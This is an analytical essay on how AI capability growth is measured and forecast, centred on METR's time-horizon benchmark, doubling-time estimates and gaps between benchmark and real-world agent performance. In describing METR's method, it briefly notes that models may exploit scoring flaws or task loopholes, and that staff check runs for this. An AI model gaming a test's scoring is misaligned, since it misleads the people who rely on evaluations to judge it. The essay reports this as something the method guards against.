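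Converting ECI points into odds of success gives a quantity that doubles. A steady rise of 14 points a year then becomes steady exponential growth. But if 10 points triple the odds on one test and double them on another, the same year of progress multiplies the odds by 4.7 on the first test and by 2.6 on the second. People who argue about whether AI progress is linear or exponential are often looking at the same progress on different scales. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons before comparing them with the ECI.

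The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster that October. It also finds that reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But when it compared four measures, it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits.

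Anthropic's index is just as sensitive to the choice of dates. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much the index sped up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster period starts with Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. With the later start, the faster period covers little besides the jump to Mythos Preview, so the larger figure is weak evidence of a lasting change.

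The time horizon is usually the length of task that a system completes half the time. It has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. In a simple case, halving a model's error rate doubles its horizon. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 2 percent of the steps in a task, it has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps, and at 1 percent it has an even chance of finishing about 69. "Twice as capable" could reasonably mean "half as error-prone", which here agrees with the time horizon. Real tasks are more complicated because models can notice and correct some mistakes. Longer tasks are also harder to test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

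The next table extends four trends for five years, to show how differently they describe the same period.

| Measure | Assumed trend | Change after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fivefold a year | 3,125 times more |
| Reducible loss, from that computation alone | Exponent of 0.05 | 33 percent lower |
| ECI | 14 points a year | 70 points higher |
| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | 380 times longer |

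All four rows could come true together. None is a more exact description of "capability" than the others, but a writer who picks the first or last can make the future sound far stranger than one who picks the second.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). If so, a thousandfold increase in resources adds three equal steps of intelligence, and a billionfold increase adds nine. Altman still expects enormous effects, because he also believes that the economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially. The logarithmic rule is not evidence for that second claim, which is about the economy.

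The essay rejects the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. It criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for placing GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, then extrapolating from those levels. School grades are stages that children pass through in order, and nobody has shown that they are equally far apart. This is a good objection to "a billion times as intelligent", but a much weaker one to claims about error rates, task lengths or costs, which people can measure without defining intelligence.

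### "5,000 times more capable than GPT-4"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) forecast that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They extrapolated from METR's 2019 to 2025 data on the length of tasks that models complete with 80 percent success, using a doubling time of about seven months.

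The forecast's arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take 86 months at seven months each, and 86 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is the spring of 2030. The forecast could even be much too low. METR's updated data gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, and at that rate the same 86 months would bring growth by a factor of about a million.

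The mistake is in how O'Neill and colleagues word the result. The data measure the length of tasks, but they relabel length first as "task difficulty" and then as capability. This would require the premise that a system able to do tasks twice as long is twice as capable. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of the same kind of data casts doubt on the relabelling, since it found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Other premises are just as natural. If capability rises with the square root of task length, the factor is 71. If it rises with the logarithm, AI gains about 12 equal steps, which can't be expressed as a factor.

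The forecast is easier to understand in its original unit, task length. If GPT-4 could complete one-minute tasks with an 80 percent success rate, tasks 5,000 times longer would take 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. "By 2030, AI will complete most two-week software projects" is a clear, testable prediction with obvious economic importance. Restating it as "5,000 times more capable" makes the number larger but adds no information. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

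### From computing growth to longer tasks

The scaling law for loss stops short of tasks that anyone wants done. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect computing power to time horizons directly, in order to estimate what a slowdown in computing would do. Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

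Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help. The constant β, if positive, makes each further percentage gain harder to find than the one before. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

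If E grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value. Whenever experiments grow too fast for the difficulty of finding ideas, algorithms improve faster, which raises A and brings the ratio back down. The ratio is constant when the top and bottom grow at the same rate, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms approach this steady state within months when computing power is growing as fast as it has been.

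Let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research computing, R, then C and E both grow as fast as R, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates. The formula then implies that γ was constant too, so F is a power law. While that remains true, halving the growth rate of research computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

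The most favourable result for the popular argument comes from OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons, which grew at nearly the same rate. In this model, a billion-fold increase in research computing therefore lengthens the tasks that AI can complete about a billion-fold. Much of that gain comes from better algorithms that researchers would discover through the extra experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, while computing and time horizons each grew about 3.3-fold, which implies that γ is roughly one half. With today's algorithms frozen, a billion times more training compute would lengthen tasks only about 30,000-fold. The billion-fold figure is also far beyond anything researchers could test, since a one-hour task lengthened that much would take about 500,000 years of full-time work.

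Two straight lines on a chart are weak evidence of a causal link between compute and the time horizon. Spending, staff and the number of published papers also grew over those years, and a similar calculation could link the time horizon to any of them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on trends over time. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

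The expected relationship between computing power and time horizon roughly held over about four orders of magnitude of computing power. After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text per weight. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the explained variation to 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured only Llama's directly, with less care than METR usually takes.

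The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in 2025. Under those projections, computing power follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI systems would reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. They would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

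A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that. The first three years bring 5.1 doublings. A milestone six doublings away arrives only 6 months late, but one nine doublings away arrives 27 months late. Forecasters can therefore ignore the slowdown when looking a year or two ahead, but a forecast for 2040 depends on it almost entirely. If spending levelled off for good and research computing grew only with price-performance, the time horizon would double about every 21 months. Over ten years it would become 54 times longer, compared with 145,000 times longer if it kept doubling every 7 months.

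These delays depend on the assumption that research is limited by computing power and not by the supply of researchers. This assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also model a case in which progress depends on labour as well as computing power. If growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in computing power, perhaps because both depend on the same budgets, the original result still holds. If labour keeps growing at its old rate while growth in computing power slows, growth in the time horizon slows by less.

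The acceleration of 2026 fits the simple model poorly. OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster, but none of the published figures show research computing growing seven times faster. Some of the mismatch could come from a lag that the model ignores, since chips that a company buys in one year may not affect its released AI models until the next. The flat period before 2026 accounts for more of it. But if a large part of the acceleration came from ideas that needed little extra computing, then growth in computing power predicts growth in capability less well than the model assumes, and a slowdown in chips would delay AI by less than Whitfill and colleagues project.

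## How fast the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled

The time horizon comes closest, among common measures of AI capability, to doubling at a steady pace. Nearly every estimate of that pace relies on METR's tests of AI models on software tasks, so how METR turns the results into a doubling time matters a great deal.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The shortest tasks, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take seconds, and the longest take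 about 30 hours. METR has no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives each AI model software tools and runs it six times on each of the same tasks, with a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

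For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives 50 percent when t equals h, so the horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR reduces the weight of large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variations of one problem don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

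Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent on half-hour tasks, and 99 percent only on tasks that take people about 73 seconds. METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 percent success but not for 99 percent, because measuring that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

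Finally, METR takes the models that set a new record when they came out, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and calculates the doubling time from the line's slope.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long a model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work that people can't easily divide, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

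### The estimates since 2025

METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Adding models released up to November 2025 shortens that doubling time to 196 days. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The next table extends these estimates for five years. The last column starts from the estimated 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

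| Models and task set | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth over five years | Task length in late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, first set | 196 days (162 to 223) | 640-fold | 1.7 working years |
| Since 2023, first set | 165 days (129 to 211) | 2,100-fold | 5.6 working years |
| Since 2023, revised set | 131 days (107 to 161) | 16,000-fold | 42 working years |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. A doubling time of exactly seven months would give only 380-fold growth, to tasks of about one working year. The interval for the revised set allows growth of anywhere from 2,600-fold to 137,000-fold.

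The 42 working years in the bottom row amount to a whole career. Many people normally share work on that scale, but METR counts only tasks that are hard to split up. Few tasks that long qualify, so task length would probably stop being a useful measure well before 2030 if the faster trend continued.

METR's revision enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also changed the description or the human completion time of 53 others. Most of the removed or corrected tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a much smaller effect than the changes to the tasks.

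The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. METR calls the new trend 20 percent more rapid. Its doubling time is about 21 percent shorter, which means 26 percent more doublings in a year.

The new figure of 131 days is just inside the first set's interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the change from 165 to 131 days comes from the choice of tasks rather than from new models. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3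 and GPT-3.5.

The acceleration doesn't depend on the revision, since it also appears in the rounded figures Lee gives for well-known models. GPT-2 could do two-second tasks in February 2019 and GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, which is one doubling every 7.1 months. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026, task length doubled every 4.7 months. The four-month doubling time that some press accounts now attribute to METR's original chart appeared only in the later estimates.

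### The newest measurements

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called forecasts like this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice its horizon. This implies a doubling time of about two months, though Cotra warned against taking the number literally.

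METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was even higher, at about 14.5 hours. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The lower end equals METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. The size of the improvement is almost unknown, but Opus 4.6 is still very likely the better model, because both attempted the same tasks and an error in the length of those tasks would shift both estimates together.

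Most of this uncertainty comes from the long tasks. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Adding long tasks in January lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the revised set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve almost all of it. Measurements on that set ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, when METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

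Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next round of results on 20 November 2026. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on new tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

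Other researchers have estimated the horizons of recent models indirectly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a calculation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at the usual 50 percent success rate. Extending METR's trends for one year from Opus 4.5 gives these horizons for November 2026:

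| Doubling time | Projected horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours |
| 165 days | 25 hours |
| 131 days | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 92 hours |

Todd's range fits the 131-day trend best. It would also put the year's progress above Cotra's median and near the top of her range. The match only weakly confirms the trend, because the conversion assumes that index scores and time horizons have the same relationship in newer models as in the models METR has tested. In the tested models, each doubling of the 80 percent horizon corresponded to an increase of about five index points.

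### How much the method affects the trend

METR gives each model's logistic curve its own steepness, b. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Alexander Barry examined how much choices like this one matter, and tried using a single steepness for all models. Nguyen and Fithian report that this version better predicted results Barry had left out of the fit, and that in their own tests it beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The choice probably matters most for the strongest models, which fail so few tasks that the data barely determine how steeply their curves fall.

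Both versions assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Barry tried to relax this assumption by fitting a separate flexible curve for each model, but the predictions didn't improve. Nguyen and Fithian succeeded by fitting one flexible curve for all models together, and found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that way. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

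METR also treats each task's human time as exact, though it may come from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included:

- The intervals around the models' horizons became 14 percent wider.
- Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR averages only successful attempts, which probably leaves out many of the slower people and makes tasks look shorter than they are.
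- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

Most of these errors shift all the horizons together, so the slope barely changes. Even so, a 10 percent error in a doubling time of 131 days means that growth over five years could be anywhere from 6,600-fold to 47,000-fold.

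METR's estimate of the doubling time would be too long if it gave the hardest tasks to its strongest programmers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, which would make the best models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, because doing so would require METR's data on who attempted which task.

### Whether the curve is flattening

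Growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the last of them from November 2025. They estimated that the curve's turning point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

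A short calculation supports METR's objection that the start of an S-curve can't determine its ceiling. If E is the value that an exponential would reach and K is the ceiling, the S-curve has the value

E / (1 + E/K)

When the exponential E is a tenth of the ceiling K, the curve is 9 percent below the exponential. When E equals K, the curve is at half its ceiling and half the exponential. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, so the estimate could also be off by about a factor of two. A single measurement therefore can't reveal a slowdown until the horizon is halfway to its limit, though several measurements together could reveal it sooner.

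The S-curve's close fit is less impressive than it looks because Ge, Bastani and Bastani measured its error in minutes, while METR measures error on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon ten times too long for a model whose actual horizon is two seconds, and misses GPT-5's horizon by 20 percent. Measured in minutes, the squared error is thousands of times larger for GPT-5. A curve fitted to minimise this error will follow the last few models closely and be almost unaffected by the early ones, whose steadily doubling horizons are the main evidence for exponential growth.

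The simple S-curve does not fit the models released since then. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. If that point was around June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 1.5 to 2.3 hours on the first set of tasks, the ceiling would be three to five hours. On the revised set, it would be four to seven hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, although the lower end of its interval is still within that range. Mythos Preview can complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, so its 50 percent horizon must be considerably longer.

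The paper also proposes a model that multiplies a base ability by a reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. The product keeps growing while at least one of the two is still rising quickly, and it levels off after both have passed their turning points. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then predicts a plateau.

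Evidence from the following months also counts against that plateau. METR's November update found that gains were still exponential, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 conflicts with the idea that base models passed their turning point in 2024. Ge, Bastani and Bastani said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and did not claim a rigorous forecast of their own. Their broader idea, that growth lasts only as long as new sources of improvement replace exhausted ones, still fits what has happened since. A third source may have arrived before the first two ran out, or the first two may have had more to contribute than the fit suggested.

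### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2. The simplest curve was a straight line, which for the time horizon means a constant doubling time. The others included a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to one date, measured its error over the next six months, then repeated this with later dates.

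The data showed strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML V2. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show what form the acceleration takes. The form matters for long forecasts because a broken line implies a new, shorter doubling time that stays constant, while a hyperbola implies one that keeps shrinking.

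WeirdML V2 is weak evidence against a general acceleration, since Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three positive results come mainly from programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and AI companies have concentrated their training, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index with a line whose slope changes once. The fit put the change in April 2024, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the interval ended. The acceleration may have begun for other reasons, or the method may have dated it too early. The method requires the two parts of the line to meet, so a sudden jump in September would make the estimated date earlier. Applied to METR's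 time horizon, the same method gives a 40 percent speed-up, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

### Which causes could run out

Around the time of the first reasoning models, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation for each answer, and had them write out intermediate steps. Epoch AI points out that these changes arrived within the same few months, so the trends alone can't show how much each contributed.

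The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete now grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the speedup to growth in reinforcement learning. It expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

Arithmetic supports the idea that this gain is temporary. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 took about 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining stays the same, a developer starting from that level can increase reinforcement learning tenfold, to equal pretraining, while increasing total training compute only 1.8-fold. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the first increase takes less than five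 months and the second more than a year. The transition was already under way in mid-2025, when Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took between 10 and 100 percent as much compute as pretraining.

The extra computation for each answer also has a limit. A programmer who earns $50 an hour would cost $600 for a 12-hour task. If a model uses $6 of computation on the same task, its developer could raise that amount a hundredfold before the model cost as much as the person. After that, unless the model was also faster or better, customers would have little reason to pay more, and computation per task could grow only as fast as computing became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, which is much slower than any estimate of the growth in time horizons.

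The trend has sped up at Anthropic, though it should have begun to slow by now if these two gains were the whole explanation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

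Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the speed-up. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff without training larger models. But they have different implications for the doubling time, because money and chips will eventually limit growth in spending, whereas help from AI could increase with each new model.

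## Whether the benchmark trend holds in real work

METR's time horizons come from tasks that a program can score. People who hand work to an AI system usually want something a program can't check, such as a result their colleagues will accept. If AI is improving equally fast at both kinds of task, the benchmark trend also holds for useful work, perhaps with a delay. If it is improving more slowly at useful work, a forecast for 2035 or 2045 needs a longer doubling time.

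### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, because each is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences that METR has acknowledged. None of the tasks involve cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry penalties for mistakes. Lee points out that workplace goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

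METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a scale up to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 blog post. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and the trend gives no direct evidence about work messier than the tasks METR tested. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

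METR times people who are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much faster, so the benchmark overstates how much of an experienced employee's time a model can replace.

These differences could affect the length of the time horizon without affecting its growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. According to Second Thoughts, the growth rates could differ too, just as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than solar panels.

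In March 2026 METR published a more direct test of usefulness. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects, where a model's change to the code passes if automated tests succeed. METR found that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would not merge roughly half of the passing changes that recent AI agents wrote.

Rejections like these can leave a model with no 50 percent time horizon for mergeable work, not just a shorter one. Suppose a model passes the tests on 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks, and maintainers accept half of the passing changes at every length. Its success rates fall to 25 and 40 percent, and even on trivial tasks the rate stays below 50 percent. Better models, prompting or human feedback could raise the share of passing changes that maintainers accept.

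### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

A later report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier sorted the tasks by how long a person would take and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

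OpenAI also announced in that report that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, so this is a much weaker claim than a time horizon of several days.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finished the work on their own:

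| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building training and evaluation environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for research infrastructure.

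Google published a similar chart of success by task length in October, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research and development from end to end, although it is automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

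### Naam's comparison

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He compares these lengths with estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that every five points double the 80 percent time horizon. Those estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high.

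Part of the gap was predictable. Naam notes that specialists can finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced researcher would need, this difference in speed could account for a factor of ten, leaving factors of 3.3 and 4.1 unexplained.

The gap between benchmarks and real work also depends on the chosen success rate. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, gives a rough estimate of 50 percent success at about 2.2 hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure matches Naam's partly by chance, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's data upward and this calculation does not. Benjamin Todd's benchmark-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50 percent success, is 14 to 18 times longer than 2.2 hours, so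 the gap at 50 percent success is only about half as large as at 80 percent.

Agents can be useful even if they can complete only short tasks on their own. In a small OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An agent that fails half the time can still save work if a researcher can quickly spot and correct its mistakes.

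### A delay or a slower trend

Suppose benchmark task lengths double every T₁ months and real-work lengths every T₂ months, and that the benchmark is ahead by a factor G. Real work will then reach X times its present length later than the benchmark does, by

delay = T₁ × log₂ G + (T₂ − T₁) × log₂ X

If the two doubling times are equal, the second term disappears and the delay is the same at every level. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months if lengths double every four months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

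If the doubling time is longer in real work, the delay relative to the benchmark grows with every doubling. The next table assumes task length on the benchmark doubles every four months. It starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 and shows when agents would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent success. The benchmark-based estimate for that level is early 2028.

| Doubling time in real work | Month-long tasks | Delay behind the benchmark | Growth over ten years |
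|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (constant gap) | 2029 | 20 months | 1.1 billion-fold |
| 5 months | 2030 | 30 months | 17 million-fold |
| 6 months | 2031 | 39 months | 1 million-fold |
| 9 months | 2033 | 67 months | 10,000-fold |
| 19 months | 2041 | 160 months | 80-fold |

Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. One can check this by applying the same logistic curve to OpenAI's published rates for March and October.

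The length of real-work tasks completed with 50 percent success rose from 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling every 5.0 months. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year over the past year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At five points per doubling, that implies a doubling every 3.7 months, or 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months. Real-work lengths grew 2.6-fold, so the gap between predicted and actual lengths widened by a factor of about 1.4. With Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year, the factor is about 1.2.

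At 80 percent success, the calculated length rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling every 19 months. This agrees with Naam and looks like a serious slowdown, but the result depends heavily on how many tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an ambiguous request, an impossible goal or a broken tool. METR removes such tasks from its benchmark when it finds them, but OpenAI's researchers still run into them in their daily work.

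If 20 percent of the requests were bound to fail, October's 46 percent success rate would mean 57.5 percent success on the rest. Repeating the growth calculation with only the requests that could succeed gives very different rates.

| Requests bound to fail | 80% length in March | 80% length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10 percent | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
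| 20 percent | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

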